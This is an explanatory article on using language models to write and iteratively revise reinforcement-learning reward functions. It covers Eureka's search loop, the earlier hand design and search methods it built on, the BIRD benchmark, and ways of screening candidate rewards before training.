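# Evolutionary search over reward functions written by language models and revised from training statistics

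## Reward design as a search problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and learns to maximize the total. The code that produces those numbers is the reward function. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand, with a lot of guesswork. Since 2023, researchers have been using large language models to write it instead. A model drafts a batch of candidate reward functions, and a training run tests each one. The model then reads a report on how the training went and rewrites the best candidate. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known system of this kind. The approach is called evolutionary search because its repeated cycle of variation and selection resembles biological evolution.

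### Teaching a robot arm to lift a cube

A simulated robot arm with a gripper has a cube on the table in front of it. Many times a second, the agent observes the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the position of the cube. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, then sets the next movement of every joint. The policy is usually a neural network that starts with random weights, so at first the arm moves aimlessly. After a few seconds the attempt, called an episode, ends and the simulator puts the cube back.

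A training algorithm adjusts the network so that movements that led to more reward become more likely. The objective is the total reward over the episode, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early reward count more than late reward. One complete run of this process, often millions of steps long, is called a policy training.

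The obvious reward for the arm is 1 whenever the cube is off the table and 0 otherwise. The designer must choose how high the cube has to be. A tutorial for the SAPIEN simulator uses 2 cm, while IsaacLab Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation* uses 4 cm. This is a sparse reward. It matches the goal exactly, but the agent learns almost nothing from it at first, because an arm moving at random will practically never grip the cube and raise it. Every attempt scores 0, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. *DrS* (2024), a paper on learning rewards from data, describes the same exploration problem in pick-and-place tasks.

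Designers therefore add hints, a practice known as reward shaping. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documents one such environment, whose approach term is $1.5 \times (1 - \tanh(d/0.1))$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from hand to cube. This term equals about 0.007 per step when the hand is 30 cm away, about 0.36 at 10 cm, and 1.5 at contact. A second term, with a weight of 30, applies once the cube is more than 4 cm up and the hand is within 5 cm of it. Further terms reward carrying the cube to a target. Each named term is called a reward component.

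The designer had to choose every number in that reward function. The 0.1 sets how close the hand must get before the reward rises noticeably. The 5 cm condition prevents the agent from earning credit for flicking the cube into the air. If the designer had given lifting a weight of 1 instead of 30, an agent could have done quite well by hovering beside the cube and never risking a grasp. According to SAPIEN's tutorial, such definitions are "usually heuristically designed".

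The task score measures how often the trained arm lifts the cube in fresh attempts, say 95 times out of 100. It is distinct from the reward, because an arm that hovers without lifting the cube can collect plenty of reward and still have a task score of zero. IsaacLab Arena's code defines dense reward terms for reaching, grasping and lifting separately from the success condition, which a flag disables during training.

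Results also depend on chance, because the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory movements and often the cube's starting position are random. A number called the seed fixes them for a given run. The same reward can succeed under one seed and fail under another, so a single run is weak evidence about a reward. Ma and colleagues trained a policy five times under each final reward and averaged the results.

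### The formal problem

Write $M$ for the environment, $R$ for a reward function, $A_M$ for the training procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and $F$ for the task score. The reward design problem is to find

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(A_M(R))\right]$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness of training. From the inside out: choose a reward, train a policy on it, score the policy, and average over seeds. Ma and colleagues took the definition from earlier work and added that every part of the problem, the reward included, is code. In their version the designer can use $F$ only by query, handing over a policy and getting a number back.

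Most of the difficulty comes from $A_M$. Machine learning normally improves a model by following a gradient, which measures how the score would change if each parameter changed slightly. Edits to a program's code, such as adding a line or swapping a condition, are discrete, so they have no gradient. A numerical weight can change slightly, but its effect on $F$ passes through millions of simulated steps, with collisions and random exploration, and $F$ may only count successes. Researchers can sometimes differentiate through all of training when the learner is small and the reward is smooth. Otherwise, they try a candidate reward and look at its score.

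Evaluating each candidate reward function requires training a policy. In the robot-navigation experiments in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018), training one agent took 5 million steps and about 12 hours.

### Why the best reward can differ from the task score

A designer who wants $F$ may still do better by training on a different reward. One reason is that sparse rewards are hard to learn from, as the cube shows. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) makes the point more generally, with an experiment that has few enough reward functions to search them all.

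Their agent lives on a grid of six squares by six, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, their word for the task score, is the number of time steps on which it is not hungry. Eating satisfies hunger for a single step and is impossible while the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness by itself. A reward function here is a table of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The three authors tried 3,240 such tables, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

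| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step if it is also thirsty, although the fitness function does not include thirst. Every reward table that beat the best table that ignored thirst had such a penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties was useful. Some tables led the agent to drink enough but eat too rarely.

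A reward that was positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learner's initial value estimates. These are close to zero, so small negative rewards make the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, which leads it to explore. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect.

In a second experiment, with 54,000 candidate rewards, the food was inside boxes. In one condition, no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life, so fitness stayed at zero until then whatever the agent did. The best reward penalised a half-open box slightly less than a closed one, so the agent practised opening boxes and already knew how when the food appeared.

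These gains come from the limits of the learner. An agent with unlimited experience could in principle train on $F$ alone. The best reward therefore depends on the learner, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They tested 5,196 reward tables on a version of the same grid with episodes of 200 steps. The tables' ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking at 0.8, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One table gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. It scored between 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

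Their results also limit the lesson from 2009. For two common deep learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, the task score itself was the best of the tables they tested. They tested only 107 tables with these algorithms because, even on a toy problem, each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train. Testing all 5,196 tables at ten runs each would have taken roughly 100 to 400 days of machine time per algorithm.

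### How people do it by hand

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes how a designer manually develops a reward for a simulated humanoid that should travel fast. The designer starts by rewarding distance travelled, trains a policy and watches the result. The humanoid might run with its arms flailing or roll along the ground. The designer then adds a term for energy spent or for an upright torso, or adjusts the weights, before retraining and watching again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that people in the field jokingly call this process "graduate student descent".

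Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues, citing the same survey, report that 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal. The sample is small, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also found trial-and-error design pervasive in the published driving research it reviewed.

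Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards. Each person had an hour to train an agent for the hungry and thirsty grid, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone. In the end, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed the task in at least some layouts of food and water.

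The usual mistake was to score each state by how good it seemed, forgetting that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. The participants were mostly doctoral students, plus seven advanced undergraduates, so the 53% may overstate the error rate of experienced engineers. But most of them worked with only a four-by-four grid, and reward design for real robots can go wrong in many more ways.

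### Search before language models

Singh and colleagues could try every table because their tables had four entries. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a program and the exhaustive search with genetic programming. This method keeps a population of programs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the better ones by random alteration and recombination. On the same grid, with the same two inputs, the evolved program beat the best table because it could use values between the table's coarse steps. Niekum also gave the programs up to four irrelevant inputs, random integers between 0 and 4, which slowed progress relatively little. The full study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), reported a slight gain when the world stayed the same and a larger one when it changed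 during the agent's life or when that life was short.

A second line of work fixed the reward's components and searched only over their weights. Chiang and colleagues used six terms for a robot driving to a goal: a penalty per step, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles, and arrival. Their method, AutoRL, trained up to 100 agents at a time with different weights, scored each by whether it reached the goal, and used a gradient-free optimiser to choose the next weights. It then searched over the size of the neural network in the same way. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days.

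The tuned agent scored 0.90 on the training objective against 0.54 for a hand-tuned one, though some of that gain may come from the network search. In unfamiliar buildings the two agents performed much more similarly, with success rates of 89% and 86.5%. Faust and colleagues then applied the reward search alone to four standard simulated movement tasks. In the hardest, a humanoid has to travel as far as it can. On that task, with one of the two learning algorithms they used, tuning the reward beat tuning the algorithm's settings by 489%. In both studies a person still had to think of the components.

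Language models came in through a template. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 turn a spoken-style instruction into settings for a fixed menu of reward terms. Given an instruction to lift an apple to 0.5 m, the model first completes a form whose sentences have blanks in them, stating which object the palm should approach and how high that object should go. A second prompt then turns the completed form into calls to ready-made functions, one for the distance between palm and apple and one for the apple's height. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of penalties for missing each target:

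$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ measures how far the robot's state $s$ and action $a$ are from the target $\psi_i$, and $n_i$ turns that error into a non-negative penalty. The model sets the targets and the weights $w_i$.

Yu and colleagues replaced policy training with a planner that recomputed the robot's movements at every control step, so a user could watch the result immediately and ask for corrections in words. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, against 50% for a version in which the model called ready-made movement skills. Without the form, the model often left out the rewards for intermediate steps that shaping is meant to supply: told to open a drawer, it wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. The team listed the fixed menu of reward terms as a limitation and proposed writing rewards from scratch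 as the next step.

In Eureka, a language model reads the environment's source code and writes the entire reward function in Python, so it can use any variable the simulator exposes and combine variables in any form. In one example from Ma and colleagues, successive edits changed a constant, replaced a raw distance with an exponential function of it, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. AutoRL could have made only changes to constants, while genetic programming could in principle have made all three edits by chance.

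The language model's edits also draw on more information than AutoRL's optimiser had, which was a set of weights and one score for each trial. A language model can use a written account of what each component did during training, and it can infer roughly what a variable called `fingertip_pos` refers to.

A language model cannot reliably predict which of its reward functions will work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the code checks. After a million training steps with each function, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

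## The basic loop, step by step

A Eureka search needs a short description of the task, the source code of the environment, and a task score $F$ that the program can compute for any trained policy. The rest runs without a person. With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, one search goes like this:

```
best = nothing yet
repeat for N = 5 rounds:
    get K = 16 candidate rewards from the language model
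    train one policy on each candidate and score it with F
    winner = this round's candidate with the highest score
    if winner scores higher than best: best = winner
    next prompt = instructions + winner's code + report on its training
return best
```

Ma and colleagues ran this whole search five times per task, each time from nothing, and kept the best result.

### The prompt

The opening prompt instructs the model to act as a reward engineer and write a Python function that will help the agent learn the task. The task description can be very short, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible" for the simulated humanoid.

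Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' own descriptions where they existed, including some that contradict the task names. The text for DoorCloseInward describes opening a closed door, while its $F$ counts a success when the handle distance is below 0.5. The text for DoorOpenInward describes closing an open door, while its $F$ requires a distance above 0.5. With such descriptions, only the ranking by $F$ can push the search towards the right behaviour.

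The environment's code follows, with any reward function removed. A script extracts only the part that computes the agent's observations. This makes the prompt cheaper and short enough for the model's context window. It also hides the simulator's internals, so the same prompt should work with a different simulator. In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues gave two reasons for showing the model code. The first is that language models learn programming from existing code, so they should write better rewards in the style of that code. The second is that the code shows which variables a reward can use.

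The humanoid's observation code, for example, reads the torso's position from columns 0 to 2 of an array named `root_states`, and its velocity from columns 7 to 9. In one search, the model then wrote `forward_velocity = root_states[:, 7]` and took the torso's height from column 2, column numbers that a person would have had to look up.

The prompt ends with formatting rules. The reward function may take only variables that the environment already has. If the model passes a reward component through an exponential or similar function, it must give that component its own named constant, called a "temperature", which sets how sharply the component responds. The reward function must return the total reward and a dictionary of the components.

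### Why the components come back separately

The reward function returns a total and a Python dictionary, which pairs the name of each component with its value, such as `{"velocity_reward": 1.05, "posture_reward": 3.26}`. The agent learns only from the total, here 4.31, but the search needs the separate values to report on the training afterwards. The function has to return them because they otherwise exist only while it runs and can't be recovered from the total.

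Without the values of the individual reward components, the report could contain little beyond the task score, and Ma and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't show why a reward failed. The components' names also help, since the model can match each row of numbers to the line of code that produced it. When Ma and colleagues cut the report down to the task score, the average result on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

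### Sixteen drafts at once

The model writes all 16 candidates independently from the same prompt. They differ because language models generate each word partly at random.

Some drafts crash. If each one fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a whole batch of $K$ fails is $p^K$. With half of all drafts failing, that is

$$0.5^{16} \approx 0.000015$$

or one round in about 65,000. A search that wrote a single draft per round would lose every second round. Ma and colleagues found at least one working reward among the first 16 in every environment they tried.

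This protection weakens quickly as $p$ rises. If nine drafts in ten fail, the whole batch fails 18.5% of the time. A confusing variable name in the environment code could raise the failure rate this much, because it would affect every draft. Even when some drafts work, bugs leave fewer candidates to choose from. At $p = 0.5$, only about eight of the 16 remain.

The same arithmetic applies to quality. If one draft in ten is good, a batch of 16 contains at least one good draft about 81% of the time. Identifying a good draft still requires training runs.

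### Training and ranking

The system trains one policy on each working candidate, using the PPO algorithm with the environment's default settings. The simulator, Isaac Gym, runs on graphics processors, which can make training up to a thousand times faster. One search of five rounds took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors. Each search needs up to 80 training runs, so the five searches for one task need up to 400.

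The program then scores each policy with $F$, whose form depends on the task. For the humanoid, $F$ is the distance gained per step. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, it is 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For a robot hand turning an object, it counts consecutive successes at reaching a target orientation. The language model receives only the resulting values, never the formulas.

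In Ma and colleagues' worked examples, a candidate's score is the highest value of $F$ during its training. One reward for the robot hand scores 9.29, although the last value in its report is 8.83.

Results vary with the random seed, so training only once per candidate makes the ranking noisy, and the winner's score tends to overstate how well its reward performs on average. A larger batch makes this worse because it is more likely to include a lucky run. Eureka still trains each candidate once during the search and retrains only the final reward several times.

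### The report and the rewrite

Only the winner gets a report, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. It lists ten values for each component, taken at regular intervals during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the task score and for the length of episodes. Here are four of the ten points for a humanoid reward from the second round of one search:

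| Point in training | 1st | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity component | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture component | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length (steps) | 31.94 | 123.72 | 135.18 | 136.41 |

The velocity component was the exponential of forward speed, and the posture component was the exponential of torso height. By the end of training, the velocity component was about 60 times as large as the posture component, so the agent had almost no incentive to improve its posture.

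The mutation prompt follows the report and contains a request for an improved reward, with advice on reading the numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes during training, the agent is failing to optimise it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it to a proper range. The model must also discuss each component before writing code.

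For the humanoid, the model first dropped a component that was zero throughout training. In the next round, it identified the posture values as nearly constant. It divided speed by 5 inside the exponential, so a speed that used to give a reward of about 204 now gave about 2.9. It also divided height by 10 and added a penalty for energy use. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The model's explanations are less dependable than this example suggests. In a search on the robot hand, the model added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, above a threshold of 5. When the object's angular speed $\omega$ is over 5, the code subtracts $e^{-10(\omega - 5)}$. This is close to 1 just above the threshold, but falls to 0.007 at 5.5 and is practically zero at 6, so an object spinning at twice the threshold incurs almost no penalty. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Some of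 that may be luck, since each candidate was trained only once, or the narrow penalty may have helped for a reason the model did not give. Eureka keeps a reward if its policy scores well, and has no step that checks the model's reasoning.

The advice in the prompt can also mislead. In that search, the hand's rotation component stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for nearly all of training, which by the prompt's rule means that the agent cannot optimise it. Meanwhile, the task score climbed steadily from 0.83 to 8.83. The component probably stayed flat because the environment sets a new target as soon as the hand reaches the old one, so the average distance to the target hardly falls even as the hand gets better. The model described the component as "mostly adequate" and did not change it.

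### Five rounds, five restarts

The next prompt contains the original instructions, the latest winner and its report. The program deletes everything else from earlier rounds. Ma and colleagues describe the process as Markovian, meaning each step depends only on the one before. A component that failed in round one can come back in round four because the model has no record of the failure.

The parent of each round is the winner of the previous round, even if an earlier reward was better. Suppose policies trained with the winners of five rounds succeed in 60%, 75%, 70%, 72% and 74% of attempts. Round four builds on the 70% reward, and round five builds on the 72% reward. The search still returns the 75% reward, because the program stores the best one separately, but no round after the third revises it.

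Every later round builds on one early winning reward function, so a poor start can hold back the whole search. Ma and colleagues therefore restarted the search five times, a standard precaution in optimisation. A user who already has a reward function can also use it in place of the first round's output. In a task where two robot hands pour from a kettle into a bucket, the benchmark's own reward gave a success rate of 11%, and the best revision after one round reached 91%.

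### One round of button pressing

The button-press round from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which uses a batch of eight reward functions, shows these steps in order. Button-press is a task in Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks. Each attempt lasts 500 timesteps and succeeds if the goal condition holds on at least one of them.

The eight rewards are labeled A to H. A is the one whose policy reached 89%, and H is the one whose policy never succeeded. Each reward gets a million training steps, or 2,000 attempts at the button, so the whole round uses eight million steps.

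A search that wrote only one reward could have ended up with either. Even with only one training run per reward, a gap of 89 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though a gap of four or five points between two good rewards easily could be.

Eureka now keeps A and discards the other seven and their training records. The report lists the values of A's three components, `reach`, `press` and `center`, during training alongside the success rate, and the model uses it to revise A into a new reward, A′. In a full search, the model writes eight revisions of A at this point, and Eureka chooses between them after another eight million steps of training.

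### Eureka's results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, using GPT-4, on 29 tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, require two robot hands to work together, for example to open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other. They compared Eureka's rewards with the reference rewards that the benchmarks' designers had written by hand.

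Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward and averaged their scores. They measured each policy at ten evenly spaced points in training and used the best result as its score. They evaluated the reference rewards in the same way. Under this method, a policy's score doesn't fall if it learns the task and then forgets it.

Eureka's main reported result is that it outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat the reference reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the figure appears to include ties.

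The second headline figure is an average normalised improvement of 52%. The tasks have scores in different units, so Ma and colleagues converted them to a human-normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

Method, Human and Sparse are the task scores of policies trained on the new reward, the reference reward and $F$, respectively. Suppose a running robot reaches 2 m/s when trained on $F$, 4 m/s with the reference reward and 5 m/s with Eureka's. The human-normalised score is $(5-2)/(4-2) = 1.5$. Eureka's robot is 25% faster than the one trained on the reference reward, but its gain over training on $F$ is 50% larger. A score of 1 normally means the new reward matches the reference reward, and 0 means no gain over training on $F$.

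The score becomes unstable when the reference reward is hardly better than $F$. With success rates of 5% for Sparse, 10% for Human and 65% for Eureka, the score would be 12. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet task scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without the upper limit, the 11.98 would have raised the average over 29 tasks by 0.31. The lower limit helps Eureka, since a task on which it did worse than $F$ counts as 0 instead of a negative number.

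The scale also breaks down when the reference reward does worse than $F$. If the robot reached 4 m/s when trained with $F$, 2 m/s with the reference reward and 5 m/s with Eureka's, the score would be 0.5, which looks worse than human even though Eureka's reward produced the fastest robot.

The cabinet reward also shows how different these functions can be from what a person would write. Two of its terms, for moving the gripper to the handle and closing the fingers on it, are each at most 1. The third is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open, and it reaches about 2,400 at the success threshold of $x = 0.39$. Over the states the agent visited in training, this reward had a correlation of −0.30 with the reference reward. Most of Eureka's rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks.

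The comparison favours Eureka in one respect, because each result is the best of five searches, which tested up to 400 candidates against the same $F$ later used in the comparison. There is no sign that the benchmark designers searched nearly as hard for a high $F$. The PPO settings, however, favour the humans, because Ma and colleagues kept the benchmarks' settings, which the designers had tuned to work with the reference rewards. Memorisation is less of a worry than usual because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended.

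Ma and colleagues also ran a version of Language to Rewards, the template system of Yu and colleagues, with reward terms taken from the human designs where possible. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a ball but much worse on harder ones. Eureka was ahead after its first round, when both systems had tried 16 rewards per run, so free-form code had an advantage before any revision.

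Eureka performed worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, but it still matched or beat the reference rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks. It also worked in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where the humanoid reached a forward velocity of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one.

The best-known demonstration was a simulated robot hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, trained a policy on it, and then kept the same reward while training the policy on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Neither a policy trained on the spin from the start nor one trained only on random orientations completed a single turn. The result therefore depended on both Eureka's reward and a training schedule that people designed.

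### BIRD, a common test for later systems

Many later systems changed parts of this loop, but their papers are difficult to compare because the systems use different robots, learning algorithms and budgets, and some rank candidates by a measure that others do not have access to. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this with BIRD, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, released in October 2026. BIRD implements 14 published methods, two of them in simplified form, as different settings of one program. An experimenter can change a single setting, such as whether each policy starts from scratch, and keep the rest fixed.

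The main comparison covers six of the published methods on 21 tasks. Eureka, REvolve, R\*, RF-Agent and CARD are supervised, meaning they use the benchmark's own score or its reference reward during the search. RDA is unsupervised and uses neither. It ranks candidates by having a vision-language model rate frames from recorded attempts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Examples | Steps per policy training | Searches per method and task |
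|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World MT10 | 10 | Opening a drawer, inserting a peg | 1 million | 10 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 5 | Hopping, swimming | 1 million | 10 |
| Assistax | 4 | Feeding a person, scratching an itch | 20 million | 5 |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | Walking, crawling | 1 million | 5 |

Each search except CARD's tests eight candidate rewards per round for five rounds, which requires 40 policy trainings. CARD writes one reward at a time and trains only four policies, so its results come from about a tenth of the training budget. Claude Opus 5 writes every reward and also rates the recordings for RDA. All methods use the same learning algorithm on a given benchmark. Meta-World and MuJoCo use a deliberately modest version of PPO, because a stronger learner can solve several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between methods.

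The version of Eureka in BIRD differs somewhat from the 2023 system. Its batches are half the size, and its results are averages over five or ten searches instead of the best of five. Outside Meta-World, it ranks candidates by the reference reward their policies collect, which is more informative than a success rate.

Even with the modest learner, the published methods are already close to the maximum on six of the ten Meta-World tasks, including the button press, so differences between methods can show up only on the other four: pushing an object, picking and placing one, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. All 21 tasks are simulated robotic control, so BIRD provides no evidence on games or other uses of reinforcement learning. The benchmarks are public, and the models may have seen material about them in training. The experiments also did not vary the model that writes the rewards or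 the one that judges them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different results in the same loop in 2023, so a method that leads in BIRD with Claude Opus 5 may not lead with another model.

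## Checking candidates before training

Policy training uses most of the compute in a search, so several systems try to discard bad candidates before it starts. A program can run a reward function briefly to check that the code works. It can also apply the function to recordings of earlier attempts and compare the rewards that good and bad attempts would have earned.

### Does the code run?

Language models make ordinary programming mistakes, such as using an undefined variable or subtracting arrays of different lengths. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction until the code ran, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Eureka's) describes Sony AI's similar system for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The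 system calls each function on randomly sampled states and actions, and if the call fails, it includes the error trace in the next prompt.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a system called CARD in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*. When a draft reward function produces an error, CARD discards it and asks the model for a new one, up to ten times. The researchers chose not to send the error message back because they worried that a model trying to remove the error might change the logic of the reward. The easiest fix is often to delete the failing line, which may contain an important term.

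Sun and colleagues also measured how often first drafts and revisions failed to run, using one version of GPT-4 for all the systems that write free-form code. The failure rate was 48% for Text2Reward without its repair step, 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD. Xie and colleagues had reported only 10% for Text2Reward, perhaps because Sun and colleagues had to use a later version of GPT-4. Failure rates also varied widely between tasks. CARD's drafts never failed on eight of the 12 tasks but failed 57% of the time on opening a cabinet drawer. Even at that rate, ten independent drafts would all fail only about 0.4% of the time.

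*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies the same checks to every method. The code must parse, define a function with the expected inputs and outputs, and contain no forbidden symbols. It then runs for one environment step and must return finite numbers in the right shape within 60 seconds. The numbers must be finite because a division by zero can produce an infinite reward, which could ruin the policy's network. After a failure, CARD gets up to ten retries and RF-Agent eight. Eureka, REvolve, R\* and RDA get none and lose the draft. This matters little when a strong model writes the code, and the paper notes that checks for coding errors are most useful with weaker models.

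Running a reward function for a single step can miss some bugs. Suppose a reward for lifting a cube adds a bonus only once the cube is off the table, and the bonus line contains a misspelled variable. Python doesn't report the error until it reaches that line, which may be thousands of attempts into training. Testing on random states, as in the Gran Turismo check, would expose the error only if the cube was in the air in some of them. Execution checks also can't detect a reward that runs without errors but has the wrong sign.

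### Comparing successes with failures

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt. Once a search has trained a policy, it can store the policy's trajectories and compute the rewards they would have received under any new reward function. This takes very little time because the robot doesn't have to move again.

CARD uses stored trajectories to decide whether a revised reward deserves training. It always trains a policy on its first reward, since there are no trajectories yet. It collects 100 trajectories from each training run and labels each one a success or a failure. A later reward is "order-preserving" if every success earns more per step than every failure:

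$$\min_{\text{successes}} \bar r \; > \; \max_{\text{failures}} \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step. Sun and colleagues use the average because many environments end an attempt as soon as it succeeds. A failed attempt then lasts longer and can collect more reward just by continuing. In practice, CARD relaxes the condition and requires the successes to out-earn the failures in more than 80% of cases. If the reward falls short, CARD skips the training and shows the model the percentage and an example of each kind of trajectory.

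Sun and colleagues give an example from a task in which a robot arm lifts a cube by 20 cm. The table lists two successive versions of the reward and the scores each gives the same two stored trajectories.

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on distance from gripper to cube | −2 | −1 |
| Weight on size of movements | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Weight on height of cube | 2 | 10 |
| Reward per step for gripping | 0.5 | 0.5 |
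| Successful attempt (104 steps), total | −170.08 | −85.04 |
| Successful attempt, average per step | −1.64 | −0.82 |
| Failed attempt (200 steps), total | −33.37 | −15.37 |
| Failed attempt, average per step | −0.17 | −0.08 |

Under both versions of the reward function, the failed attempt earned more per step than the successful one. After the first result, the model halved the penalties and multiplied the lifting weight by five. Its stated reason was that the successful attempt had received its lifting reward too late to make up for the penalties.

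The totals contradict that explanation. The successful attempt's total fell to exactly half its earlier value, so all of it must have come from the two penalties and none from the lifting and gripping terms. Increasing the lifting weight could not have helped. A successful lift should have earned something from both terms, so the program probably stored or rescored this trajectory incorrectly. CARD has no step that would catch such an error, and the model kept adjusting weights to fit the resulting totals.

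The check also needs a signal showing which attempts succeeded. CARD doesn't use the benchmark's reference reward for this. In the BIRD experiments, it uses Meta-World's success flag, and on the other benchmarks it accepts every reward. If the first policy never succeeds, there are no successful attempts to compare with the failures.

### Agreement with past preferences

Some tasks have no clear line between success and failure. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues wanted a car that wins races with good sportsmanship, so their system stores preferences between pairs of agents instead. After each round, a vision-language model compares the trained agents two at a time. The system then uses these preferences to screen the next round's rewards with the trajectory alignment coefficient:

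$$\sigma = \frac{2P - |D|}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of stored comparisons and $P$ is the number that the reward agrees with, meaning that it gives the preferred agent's trajectory a higher average reward. A reward that agrees with 8 of 10 comparisons has a coefficient of $(16 - 10)/10 = 0.6$. The coefficient is 1 if the reward agrees with all the comparisons, 0 if it agrees with half, and −1 if it agrees with none. The system drafts ten rewards per round and trains policies on the five with the highest coefficients.

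*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduced a slightly different form of the coefficient to help people who write rewards by hand. It measures how closely a reward's ordering of trajectories matches a person's, and the person doesn't have to rank them all. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with practitioners. Participants guided by the coefficient produced policies with higher success rates and reported 30% lower mental workload, though they still went through about 40 versions of their rewards.

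Ma, Subramanian and colleagues concluded that filtering candidates by the coefficient was unlikely to have helped much in the Gran Turismo system. They pooled 400 preferences from their experiments and tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two agents the judge would prefer after training. It needed about 100 stored preferences to do comfortably better than guessing. Their searches collected ten preferences per round for four rounds, so even the last round had only 30 available.

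Ten preferences are few enough that a reward can match most of them by chance. They come from comparing five agents in every possible pair. If the preferences form a consistent ranking, a reward that orders the agents at random will agree with at least eight of the ten, and so reach 0.6, about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). In a batch of ten such rewards, at least one would reach 0.6 about 71% of the time.

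A designer can avoid this shortage by collecting trajectories before the search begins. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that moves through crowds. A simple rule ranks the stored trajectories by success, then by progress towards the goal, then by collisions. Each candidate reward's score is the rank correlation between its ordering of the trajectories and the rule's, averaged over moments and scenarios. The language model mutates and combines rewards for several generations using this score alone, and each generation takes only minutes of processor time. Policy training comes later, first with small policies and then at full scale.

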